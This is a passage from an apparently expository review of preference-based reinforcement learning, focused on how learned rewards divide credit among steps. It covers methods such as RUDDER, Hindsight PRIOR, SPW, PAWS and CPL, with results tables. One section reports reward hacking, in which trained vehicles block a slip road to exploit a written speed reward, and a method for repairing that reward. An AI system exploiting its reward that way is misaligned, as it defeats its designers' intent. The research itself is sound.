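Lists alone added 7 to 16 percentage points. On two of the tasks, the new formula alone added more than lists alone did, and on the box task neither helped much without the other. So part of the headline gain comes from the formula rather than the extra pairs. None of it comes from exploration, because the agents learned from fixed recordings. Choi and colleagues built those recordings to avoid the weakness of D4RL, where an agent can do well with an uninformative reward.

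The advantage of lists shrinks when ties are common. Choi and colleagues made their synthetic labeller less discerning, so that it called more pairs equal, and at the coarsest setting in a button-pressing task, lists did about as well as separate pairs. Ties are also common when rewards are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of segments contain the rewarded event, and the labeller calls all the others equal. Placing each ordinary segment in the list then takes about one question, so 100 answers produce a list of about 100 segments, one of which contains the event on average. If the 100 answers are spent on separate pairs, they cover 200 segments, two of which contain the event on average. The list therefore compares its one event with every ordinary segment, but shows the labeller half as many events.

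Lists also depend on a consistent labeller, since one wrong answer can misplace a segment and create many wrong pairs. When Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of the labels at random, lists still lost less performance than separate pairs. Random errors may do less harm than those of a person with circular preferences.

A more recent experiment found no clear benefit from ranking. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rank three to five still images of a robot arm at once. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the labeller has a 67 per cent chance of picking the best first and then a 73 per cent chance of ordering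 the other two correctly, so the correct ranking has a probability of 49 per cent.

The results depended on the task. For opening a drawer, the two systems that compared images in pairs succeeded in 89 and 92 per cent of attempts, and the Plackett-Luce versions in 74 to 86 per cent. For closing a door, the best Plackett-Luce version succeeded in 54 per cent and both pairwise systems in 39 per cent. With five runs per version, standard errors were as large as 22 percentage points. Katkuri and colleagues also split each ranking into pairs and used these to train with the Bradley-Terry model. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference between this and training on the full ranking.

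The experiment is also a poor guide to rare rewards because its instructions told the labelling model to look for progress, such as how far the drawer had opened. A still image shows the progress made by earlier actions, so the model could reward a half-open drawer long before the task was complete. This may be why single images worked here even though single-step comparisons had failed for Christiano and colleagues.

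### Segments or whole trajectories

Longer segments make more pairs informative but spread each label over more steps. Both effects are strongest when whole trajectories are compared. If the event happens on average once in 1,000 steps, about 69 per cent of random pairs of 1,000-step trajectories are informative, but each label changes the reward of all 1,000 steps on each side.

Lee and colleagues found that the four-legged robot learned more from longer segments than from single steps, and suggested that longer segments give the labeller more context. Their result does not show at what length segments become too long. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compared whole trajectories of 100 to 5,760 steps in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

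Their method starts from a reward written by a person, which an agent may exploit. In a simulated motorway task, for example, the written reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the trained vehicles blocked a slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could keep moving. The method learns a correction to the written reward from comparisons that pair a trajectory from the current policy with one from a reference policy, such as a policy that imitates a few examples of human driving. These pairs are informative because an exploit usually appears in only one of the two trajectories, even if random behaviour would rarely produce it.

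In all four tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative within the number of labels tested, with synthetic labels and three runs per task. The results were still noisy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that credit assignment over long trajectories is the cause, but they did not test this by running the same experiment with segments. They also point out that small changes in a learned reward can produce large changes in the policy, which could cause instability even if credit were assigned correctly.

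They accepted the credit problem that comes with whole trajectories because short segments are harder to label realistically. Earlier work had found that people do not judge short segments by the sum of their rewards, so a synthetic labeller that does so would be unrealistic. Judging by how far the actions fall short of the best ones would be more realistic, but it takes a lot of computation in these tasks. The two ways of judging differ less on whole trajectories.

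The method's training loss is also designed to limit misplaced credit. When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the loss keeps the correction close to zero. When it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one. Without these two terms, performance became less stable and the correction raised the reward of the reference policy's poor actions.

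## Experiments on dividing credit among the steps of a segment

Each label covers every step of two segments, even when a system chooses its pairs carefully. The remaining option, other than giving up per-step rewards, is to help the reward model put its reward on the right steps. The test is whether this leads to better policies. An extra training term can also improve policies for reasons unrelated to credit, so the most useful experiments include a control that divides the credit evenly.

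### Spreading a known return over an episode

The idea comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with delayed rewards, where the environment reveals the return only at the end of an episode. Reward redistribution spreads that return over the steps that seem to have caused it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as every episode keeps its total. They also worked out the ideal placement. If $q(s_t,a_t)$ is the return the agent can expect after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, each step should on average receive the change in that expectation:

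$$q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Suppose an agent in the key-to-door task succeeds in 5 per cent of all episodes and in 60 per cent of those where it takes the key. Taking the key raises its chance of success by 0.55, so that step receives a reward of 0.55. Opening the door receives 0.40, and the remaining 0.05 is assigned at the start. After any step, the expected sum of future rewards is zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it, without having to connect it to a reward 200 steps later.

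Since the expected return isn't known in advance, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step and keeps a memory, to predict the final return at every step. The agent's reward is the difference between consecutive predictions, plus a correction at the end that keeps the total exact. However, the last state often reveals the outcome. If the agent is in an open doorway, the network can predict the return without using information about the key, and the key then gets no credit. To prevent this, the researchers gave the network the changes between consecutive steps as its input.

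On three small artificial tasks, the method learned much faster than standard algorithms, and its lead grew as the delay got longer. The evidence from 52 Atari games is weaker. With three runs per game, the method learned faster than its baseline in 32 games and more slowly in 20, and it finished with a higher score in 29 games and a lower one in 23. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The gains were considerable in four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose for their delayed rewards. They warn that the method may not help when rewards arrive promptly, that the network handles very long episodes poorly, and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

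The least-squares method of Efroni and colleagues is simpler, but with long episodes it requires evaluating every step for each return. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, used a random subset $I$ of $K$ of the episode's $T$ steps and scaled up the sum of their predicted rewards. For an episode with return $R$, the loss is

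$$\Bigl(R - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)^2.$$

They proved that the average of this loss over random subsets equals the full least-squares loss plus a penalty on uneven rewards:

$$T^2\cdot \mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac1K\Bigl(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. With $K=T$ the penalty vanishes. With $K=1$ every step must predict the whole return by itself, and the best solution gives each kind of step the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$. Such an even split can still tell steps apart, because a step that occurs mostly in good episodes gets a higher average.

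The experiments used simulated walking and running tasks of up to 1,000 steps, with the whole reward given at the end. With $K=64$ and 30 runs per task, the method generally beat both *RUDDER* and an even split of the reward. It also beat a version without the penalty in most tasks, so favouring even rewards helped there.

That pull would be harmful with a sparse reward. Suppose a single step has a reward of 1 in half of the 1,000-step episodes, and every other step has a reward of 0. With $K=64$, the true reward has an average loss of 7.3, because the subset usually misses the rewarded step, and when it includes that step, the estimate multiplies its reward by almost 16. A reward model that gives every step 0.0005 has an average loss of 0.25. The true reward would match that only if the subset contained about two thirds of the steps. The walking and running tasks originally gave a reward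 on nearly every step, which probably explains why even rewards suited them.

### Importance taken from a world model

A preference label comes without a return to spread. Verma and Metcalf therefore spread the return that the reward model itself predicts. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. The network is a transformer, which gives each earlier step an attention weight, a rough measure of how much that step contributes to the prediction. The average of these weights over the network's layers is the step's importance $\alpha_t$, and it sets a target for the step's reward:

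$$r^{\text{target}}_t = \alpha_t\,\hat G,\qquad \hat G = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

If a four-step segment has a predicted return of 2 and importances of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the reward targets are 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus λ times the mean squared difference between rewards and targets. The labels determine the segment's total reward, while the world model influences how much of it each step gets.

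Verma and Metcalf assume that a person judging a segment attends to the steps that best summarise it, and that these steps best predict what happens next. In Montezuma's Revenge, the attention fell on the point where the character jumped to a rope.

They tested Hindsight PRIOR on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on three walking and running tasks, with synthetic labels and five runs each. The baseline was *PEBBLE*, which Hindsight PRIOR builds on. Each score is the agent's success rate or return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on Meta-World against 0.56 for *PEBBLE*, and 0.59 against 0.48 on the other three tasks. The gain was 0.18 for sweeping a puck into a hole and 0.15 for opening a window, but only 0.03 for opening a door. Hindsight PRIOR did no better than *PEBBLE* with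 the four-legged robot, and a rival method that adds labels generated by its own reward model did better on one walking task.

Three controls help to explain the gain:

- With equal importances for all steps, the agent did about as well as with *PEBBLE*, and slightly better in some tasks. Adding a redistribution term is therefore not enough, and it matters which steps get the reward.
- Sharpening the differences between the attention weights brought no further improvement.
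- With λ so large that the preferences hardly counted, the agent learned nothing.

The last of these results is weak evidence about the quality of the attention weights. If every reward is zero, the predicted return and every target are also zero, so the extra loss is at its minimum. Without preferences, nothing in the training determines which behavior should get more reward, however good the weights are.

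Another limit of the method is that all its targets within a segment have the same sign, because attention weights are never negative. A segment in which the robot grasps an object and then drops it needs a positive reward at one step and a negative one at another, so the targets cannot be right for both steps.

These experiments could not show whether people attend to the same steps as the world model. The synthetic labeller counted every step equally, so there was no selective attention for the weights to match. The method must have helped in some other way, perhaps by steering the reward model towards events that matter for most tasks, such as contact with an object. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people might find different steps important.

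### Rewards that encode what actions do

Which steps a reward model can tell apart depends partly on which ones look alike to it. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the network treats as similar. Their method, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict an encoding of the next state from the current state and action. A single linear layer then turns the shared encoding into a reward. In one version the extra loss is

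$$-\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\,y_{t+1}),$$

the negative cosine of the angle between the predicted encoding $\hat y_{t+1}$ and the actual one $y_{t+1}$. Another version has to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates.

In the key-to-door task, the encoding has to distinguish taking the key from walking past it, because only taking it changes what the agent holds. The prediction task needs no labels, so the network can learn from every step the agent takes instead of only the labelled segments. However, prediction does not teach the network which outcomes are desirable.

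The benefits were largest with few labels. With 50 synthetic labels, *PEBBLE* reached 0.38 of the true-reward agent's return on the four-legged robot, averaged over training, and adding the second version of REED raised this to 0.83. On the two-legged walker, the figure rose from 0.21 to 0.62. With 500 labels, the walker's figure rose less, from 0.74 to 0.90. Metcalf and colleagues ran each setting ten times and found that their small change to the network's architecture did not explain the improvement.

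On the robot arm, the cosine version failed completely in both tasks. The states in this benchmark all point in nearly the same direction, so a network can score well by predicting no change. The second version helped in sweeping, but with 10,000 labels it made almost no difference to button pressing (0.65 against 0.66). When combined with an older policy-gradient method, the second version made sweeping worse at two of the three label counts.

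In a related control, Verma and Metcalf trained the reward model to give similar encodings to states with similar rewards and similar successors, without any importance weights. This improved slightly on *PEBBLE* but fell short of Hindsight PRIOR. Part of the gain from a world model seems to come from information about how the environment behaves, and part from using importance weights to distribute reward among the steps.

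### Learning the weights from the labels

A reward model can also learn the weights itself. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaced the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one. In the notation of *PEARL* (2023), a later method for robot arms, the predicted probability is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t}{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t+\exp\sum_t w^2_t\,\hat r^2_t}.$$

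Here $\hat r_t$ depends on all the steps of the segment up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ comes from an attention layer that takes the whole segment as input.

Unlike in the standard model, a segment that ends with the door opening can have a higher partial return than one that begins with it, because rewards depend on what came before. The label also no longer pushes equally on each step, because its push on step $t$ is multiplied by $w_t$.

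The labels contain no more information than before. The model fits two unknowns per step, a weight and a reward, and only their product affects the prediction. A step with a weight of 0.01 could have a learned reward of 20 and add only 0.2 to the segment's score. This matters for training the policy because *Preference Transformer* leaves using the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

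In the paper that introduced it, the transformer significantly outperformed earlier models on navigation, walking and robot-arm tasks from offline benchmarks, and its attention picked out events critical to the human decision. But Shin and colleagues showed that offline benchmarks can make a reward model look better than it is. In a later comparison on robot-arm data, the transformer often did worse than a standard reward model. Verma and Metcalf also object that it ties the reward to one complex architecture.

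*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) treats the problem as multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a collection of items and the learner has to infer what each item contributed. A caretaker who knows only which bunches of keys open a door has a similar problem. If a bunch opens the door, he knows that some key on it fits, and he can work out which one by comparing bunches that share keys. For a reward model, the trajectory is the bunch and the steps are the keys, so the learner still needs varied trajectories to compare. The framing suits interpretable models because the learner estimates each step's contribution. "Non-Markovian" means that a step's reward may depend on earlier steps, as when turning a door handle counts only if the agent has already found the key.

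### Weights from one demonstration

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets the weights from a source other than the preference labels. In its experiments, a standard reward model learned almost flat rewards within each segment. On a peg-unplugging task, the true reward was below 0.05 on more than 40 per cent of steps, but the learned reward on most steps was 0.4 to 0.5, in the middle of the range.

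The loss keeps pushing two segments apart after the preferred one has the higher predicted return, so the paper's explanation that it stops is wrong. The push only weakens, from 0.5 when the predicted returns are equal to 0.007 when the preferred segment's is 5 higher. A stronger push would not create differences between steps anyway, because it is the same for every step in a segment. Flat rewards can also fit the labels well. In a pair of 25-step segments, 0.12 more reward on every step of the preferred one is enough for a predicted probability of 95 per cent.

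The proposed method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), uses one expert demonstration of the task. For each step of a labelled segment, it finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The weights are

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-d_{k}/\tau)},$$

where the temperature τ controls how strongly they favour the closest steps. With τ = 0.7, the best setting in the experiments, four steps at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 2 get weights of 74, 18, 4 and 4 per cent. These weights go into the same formula as those of *Preference Transformer*, but the demonstration fixes them in advance, so the labels only have to determine the rewards.

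A high weight doesn't mean that a step was good. If the robot in the rejected segment reached for the box as the expert did and then knocked it over, the label lowers the reward for reaching more than for any other step. Other comparisons, in which reaching led to success, have to raise it again. The weights always sum to 1, so even a segment that looks nothing like the demonstration has a step that counts the most.

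The table shows success rates in per cent for seven of the eight robot-arm tasks in the main experiment, with 100 labels and five runs per task. All the agents learned from the same recordings, and only those in the first and last columns used the demonstration.

| Task | Copying the demonstration, no labels | Labels, standard model | *Preference Transformer* | Ranked lists (Choi and colleagues) | SPW |
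|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 17.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 46.8 |
| Sweep a puck | 16.8 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Sweep into a hole | 7.2 | 32.4 | 45.6 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| Pull a handle | 29.6 | 30.0 | 21.6 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Turn a dial | 13.2 | 34.0 | 26.4 | 44.8 | 46.4 |
| Open a drawer | 72.0 | 92.4 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 99.2 |
| Pull a lever | 15.6 | 98.0 | 75.6 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

Averaged over all eight tasks, SPW succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts, the ranked lists in 54 per cent and the standard model in 45 per cent, but results varied widely by task. SPW helped greatly in closing the box, made almost no difference in pulling the lever, and did worse than the ranked lists in pulling the handle. With 200 labels, the lists also did slightly better than SPW in turning the dial. In the sweeping task, a method that rewards similarity to the demonstration and uses no labels scored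 54.4 per cent, slightly above SPW with 100 labels. The standard deviation between runs was often 10 to 20 points, so only the larger gaps mean much.

The comparison with the standard model can't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because SPW also gets a demonstration. Copying that demonstration closed the box more often than learning from labels did. Setting τ to infinity makes the weights equal and clearly lowered success, but it also removes the demonstration, so it doesn't isolate credit assignment either. A better control gives rival methods the same demonstration. One copied it before training, one pretrained the reward model on similarity to it, and one generated extra comparisons in which the expert is always preferred. With 100 labels, none of them closed the box in more than 1 per cent of attempts, so the gain came from using the demonstration to weight the steps.

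Another control kept SPW's weights but used them as Hindsight PRIOR does, to set a target for each reward through an extra loss. With 200 labels, this variant succeeded in 37 per cent of sweeping attempts, compared with 75 per cent for SPW. The variant's success rate was also lower on the handle task (33 per cent, compared with 59 for SPW) and the dial task (38 per cent, compared with 48). The paper suggests that the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss. Combining SPW with the ranked lists gave worse results than either method alone, probably because the lists' formula does not limit how large the reward differences can grow.

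The experiments include one small test with people. Experienced annotators provided 200 labels for each of two tasks. SPW closed the box in 56 per cent of attempts, against 19 per cent for *Preference Transformer*, and swept the puck into the hole in 70 per cent, against 39 per cent. This is encouraging because a person may judge by a few key steps, unlike a labeller that adds up rewards. But the test covers only two tasks, on which SPW had already done well with synthetic labels, and it doesn't show which steps the annotators looked at.

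### Asking for the reason

A labeller could also explain the choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, added a short reason in plain language to each label, such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model that stays fixed during training turns the reason into a vector ψ and the description of the task into a vector θ. The reward model turns a segment σ into a vector φ(σ), and the segment's reward is the product $\phi(\sigma)^\top\theta$. The method splits this reward into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

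$$r_\parallel(\sigma)=\frac{(\phi(\sigma)^\top\psi)(\psi^\top\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2},\qquad r_\perp(\sigma)=\phi(\sigma)^\top\theta-r_\parallel(\sigma).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss applies to $r_\parallel$ alone. In the stricter of two versions, a further term, $(r_\perp(\sigma^1)-r_\perp(\sigma^2))^2$, keeps the remainder from explaining the choice.

Stating a reason for a preference assigns credit to features of a segment, but not to individual steps. A segment's vector is the sum of its steps' vectors, so the preference still affects every step equally, but only along the direction of the stated reason. A reason can show that a box's size mattered and its colour did not, but not when the robot did the right thing.

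Hwang and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, so a reward model could succeed by learning the colour. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the model ranked a pair correctly. In a test with two tasks, picking up and placing, the results were as follows:

| Reward model | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
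|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60% | 82% |
| Labels, with reasons as an extra loss | 62% | 80% |
| Labels, with reasons splitting the reward | 82% | 94% |

The control model in the second row had the same reasons but gained almost nothing from them, so the method's gain came from stopping the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. Without that constraint, average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87 to 73 per cent. When only a quarter of the labels had reasons, accuracy on picking up was still 78 per cent. With four tasks instead of two, the method did worse on pulling a cube (86 per cent) than the model trained on labels alone (91 per cent).

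Better rankings also led to better policies in most of these tests, although Hwang and colleagues ran each setting only three times. A program wrote the reasons for the preferences, giving "the cube is larger" for every cube comparison. In a second set of tasks, the program chose a reason according to how much each component of the known reward favoured the preferred segment. A person may give a vague reason, or one that doesn't match what decided the choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

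## Experiments on training the policy without per-step rewards

Some methods train the policy in a way that depends less on how credit is divided within a segment, rather than trying to put the reward on the right steps. One applies the learned scores only to whole segments. Others drop the reward model and train the policy, or a value function, directly on the comparisons.

### Fitted to totals, used on steps

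Taranovic and colleagues start from a mismatch between how a reward or advantage model is trained and how it is used. Preference labels train the model only on segment totals, but policy training uses its scores for single actions in particular situations. The labels don't test these individual scores, and testing the model on new comparisons won't reveal errors in them because it also checks only totals.

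They describe the mismatch as a distribution shift, meaning that the model gets different inputs in use than in training. This fits a transformer, which reads all the steps of a segment together in training and never sees a step alone. It fits a plain network less well, because a plain network scores each step separately in both training and use. The plain network's problem is that many sets of step scores fit the same labels. For both kinds of network, they propose using only the segment totals.

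### Weighting whole segments

PAWS, short for Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments, learns from a fixed set of recorded segments in three stages:

1. **Fit an advantage model.** The model gives each step a predicted advantage $\hat A(s_t,a_t)$. The segment-level advantage $\hat A(\sigma)$ is the sum over the segment, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits these sums to the labels.
2. **Weight the segments.** Each segment gets the weight $w(\sigma)=\exp(\hat A(\sigma)/\lambda)$.
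3. **Imitate in proportion to the weights.** The policy maximises
$$\sum_\sigma w(\sigma)\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$
where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action.

The exponential weights give the highest expected advantage of any reweighting of the recorded segments, for a fixed limit on how far the new distribution may move from the original. A tighter limit corresponds to a larger λ. When λ is large, the weights are nearly equal, so the policy copies bad segments almost as much as good ones. When λ is small, a few segments have nearly all the influence.

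Suitable limits vary with the task and the amount of data, so Taranovic and colleagues set the effective sample size instead:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For four segments with advantages of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the effective sample size is 3.8 when λ = 4, 2.3 when λ = 1, and 1.3 when λ = 0.5. The experimenter picks a target effective sample size, such as 10 per cent of the number of segments, and the program searches for the λ that produces it.

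This kind of update tolerates errors that cancel within a segment. If the model overrates half the steps of a segment by 0.5 and underrates the other half by 0.5, the total is still right, and so is the segment's weight. With λ = 0.5, an update that weighted each step by its own advantage would copy the overrated actions 7.4 times as strongly as equally good underrated ones.

PAWS also needs no value function, because an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. The burden of judging them falls on the labeller.

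### Segment-level and step-level updates compared

Taranovic and colleagues compared segment-level and step-level updates on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, using 64-step segments and synthetic labels. With 500 labels, segment-level updates succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts, whether the advantage model was a plain network or a transformer. Step-level updates succeeded in 67 per cent with the plain network and 63 per cent with the transformer. The largest gap was in opening a door with the transformer, where segment-level updates succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts and step-level updates in 64 per cent. The two performed almost equally well at pulling a lever.

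The gap of 11 to 15 points overstates how much scoring single steps hurts performance, because the result also depends on the algorithm that uses the scores. *Preference Transformer*, which passes per-step rewards to a standard offline algorithm, reached 73.5 per cent on the same tasks, about 5 points below PAWS.

In one of two tests that varied segment length, Taranovic and colleagues trained a separate model for each length. Step-level updates got much worse as soon as segments were longer than one step, and most of the decline had occurred by a length of about 16. Segment-level updates held up much better. Both kinds of update had fewer comparisons at longer lengths (10,000 at 64 steps, compared with 20,000 at 32), so a shortage of labels can't explain why only step-level updates got so much worse.

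The other test used one transformer, trained on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and shortened only the pieces that the policy update weighted. Success fell from 78 per cent with 64-step pieces to 76 per cent with 32 steps, 70 per cent with 16 and 64 per cent with 8, because errors cancel less in shorter pieces. This is the cleaner evidence for the mismatch, since the labels and the model were the same throughout.

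Taranovic and colleagues also measured credit assignment more directly. For each of 1,000 segments per task, they ranked the steps by the probability an expert policy assigned to the recorded action, and again by the probability the trained policy assigned to it. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.22 after segment-level updates and 0.05 after step-level updates.

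Even a correlation of 0.22 is weak, and the correlation didn't track success across tasks. On the lever-pulling task, it was −0.26 after segment-level updates, yet PAWS had the highest success rate of any method. On the task of sweeping a puck into a hole, it was 0.00, and PAWS again did best. So PAWS seems to succeed mainly by learning without accurate credit for single steps, rather than by recovering it.

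In a small test with human labels, ten people who were not among the researchers each compared 50 pairs for two tasks, and each of the ten training runs used one person's labels. On the door-opening task, PAWS succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts with the plain network and 82 per cent with the transformer, against 77 per cent for *Preference Transformer* and 74 per cent for plain imitation of all the segments. On the button-pressing task, its two versions scored 56 and 57 per cent, about the same as the 55 per cent for *Preference Transformer*. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, the plain-network version still significantly beat every rival except *Preference Transformer* on the door task, but no differences were significant on the button task.

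### From a comparison straight to a value function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed the reward network but kept the value functions. Their method, IPL, rests on a rearrangement of the equation that links them. If $Q(s,a)$ is the action-value function and $V(s')$ the value of the next state, the reward must have been

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr].$$

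For example, if an action has a value of 5, the next state has a value of 4 and the discount factor is 0.99, the implied reward is 1.04. The method adds up the implied rewards over each segment and enters the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on a comparison then raises $Q$ for every action in the preferred segment and lowers it for every action in the rejected one, with equal force. A separate update adjusts $V$, and the policy copies recorded actions in proportion to how far their $Q$ exceeds $V$.

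An extra term keeps the implied rewards close to zero. Without it, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can drift upward and raise the values. In one hopping task, removing the term cut the score from 74 to 10.

IPL thus needs one fewer network but does not solve either credit problem. Hejna and Sadigh report that it matched or beat a standard reward model on six of eight benchmarks with human labels, and that its results varied less between runs. They also found that training was sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward, because the implied reward and the policy change together.

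### From a comparison straight to the policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the value functions as well. They assume that a labeller judges by how far a segment's actions fall short of optimal ones, and that the best policy keeps some randomness. Under those assumptions the optimal advantage of an action is a multiple of the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it:

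$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

In CPL, an action's advantage is α times the log of the probability that the best policy takes it. With α = 1, an action that the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one that it takes 5 per cent of the time has −3. CPL therefore scores a segment directly from the policy, as $\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each comparison makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable and those in the rejected segment less probable, with the same weight on every step apart from the discount.

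The substitution fixes the undetermined constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. With unlimited labels from labellers who behave as the method assumes, the method recovers the best policy. With few labels, many policies fit equally well. Suppose a state allows three actions, and labellers compared only two of them and preferred each half the time. A policy that splits its choices evenly between those two fits perfectly, but so does one that takes the third action 80 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

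Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1 so that the policy favours recorded actions. With a factor of 0.5, the loss is 1.31 if both segments score −2 and 5.01 if both score −10, whereas the ordinary loss is 0.69 in both cases. With this change, the policy can reduce the loss by making both segments more probable.

With 10,000 comparisons, synthetically labeled to fit its assumptions, CPL beat a standard two-stage method on five of six Meta-World tasks. It used a quarter as many parameters and trained 1.6 times as fast on images.

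*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPPO, which uses distance instead of probability. It calculates how far the policy's action is from the recorded action at each step and averages this over the segment, weighting all steps equally. Training then moves the policy towards the preferred segment and away from the rejected segment, which again has a reduced weight.

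DPPO also trains a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. The network never scores individual steps, so the mismatch doesn't arise. It labels pairs drawn from a much larger set of unlabelled recordings, and the policy learns from those labels. Another training term keeps the prediction near 50 per cent when two segments largely overlap, because a person couldn't tell them apart.

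An and colleagues found that DPPO performed well with 100 to 500 human labels per task. On two tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, its average score was 76, compared with 48 for *Preference Transformer* and 53 for the better of two algorithms trained on the true reward. They suspect that value functions work poorly with the hand's 24 controls, so DPPO's advantage on these tasks may have little to do with credit assignment.

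### Fewer labels than imitation needs

Taranovic and colleagues ran all these methods on their ten tasks, and the table shows the average success rates in per cent. The imitation baseline copies every recorded segment and ignores the labels, so it presumably improves with more labels only because more comparisons give it more segments to copy.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all segments | 46.2 | 57.3 |
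| Learned advantage, standard offline algorithm | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| *Preference Transformer* | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| IPL | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| DPPO | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| PAWS, plain network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| Step-level update, plain network | 40 | 67 |
| Step-level update, transformer | 44 | 63 |

With 50 labels, IPL, CPL and DPPO all had lower average success rates than imitation. IPL did worse on five of the ten tasks, including opening a drawer (44 against 54 per cent), though its average was only half a percentage point lower. CPL did worse on seven, most clearly on opening a door (36 against 48 per cent). DPPO did worse on all ten and succeeded in only 1 per cent of attempts at inserting a peg.

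A likely reason CPL did worse is that it pushes the policy away from rejected segments. A segment with good actions can lose to a better one, and CPL then makes those actions less probable. Fifty comparisons cover 100 segments, most of which appear only once, so other labels seldom correct the mistake. Imitation and PAWS never push the policy away from an action, so at worst they ignore a good segment.

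DPPO's scores are weak evidence of how well the method works as An and colleagues designed it, because it had no unlabelled recordings in this comparison. The scores do show that the policy update alone learns poorly from so few segments.

PAWS did worse than imitation at opening a drawer (40 and 44 per cent for its two versions), pulling a lever and inserting a peg. At this budget, its average lead over *Preference Transformer* is at most 1.5 points. PAWS might do better with other settings, because Taranovic and colleagues kept the effective sample size at 10 per cent. In a separate test on three tasks, 10 per cent worked best with 500 labels, but a much larger share worked better with 50.

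### When good and bad actions share a segment

PAWS gives every step of a segment the same weight. If the agent takes the key, with an advantage of 2, and later drops it, with an advantage of −2, while every other action is neutral, the segment's total advantage is 0. It therefore gets the same weight as a segment in which nothing happened. With λ = 1, accurate step-level weights would be 7.4 for taking the key and 0.14 for dropping it, but the segment-level update copies both actions equally. Other segments can correct this only if taking the key appears more often in highly weighted segments than dropping it does.

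Giving every step in a segment the same weight is a bigger problem when rewards are rare. If one step in a 64-step segment opens the door, the policy copies the other 63 steps just as strongly, whether or not they led to the door. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that finer-grained weights would work better for segments of mixed quality, and suggest learning to vary the weight within a segment.

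Taranovic and colleagues' recordings seldom posed this problem. For each task, they saved four versions of one policy at different points in its training and recorded equal amounts of behaviour from each. The weakest versions succeeded in 0 to 16 per cent of attempts and the best in 80 to 100 per cent. Each segment came from one version, so it tended to be good or bad throughout, and using one weight per segment has the smallest disadvantage in that case. They consider using versions that differ in skill more realistic than adding random noise to single actions, as some earlier experiments did, because people who operate a robot also differ in skill. They expect step-level weights would probably do better on data with such noise.

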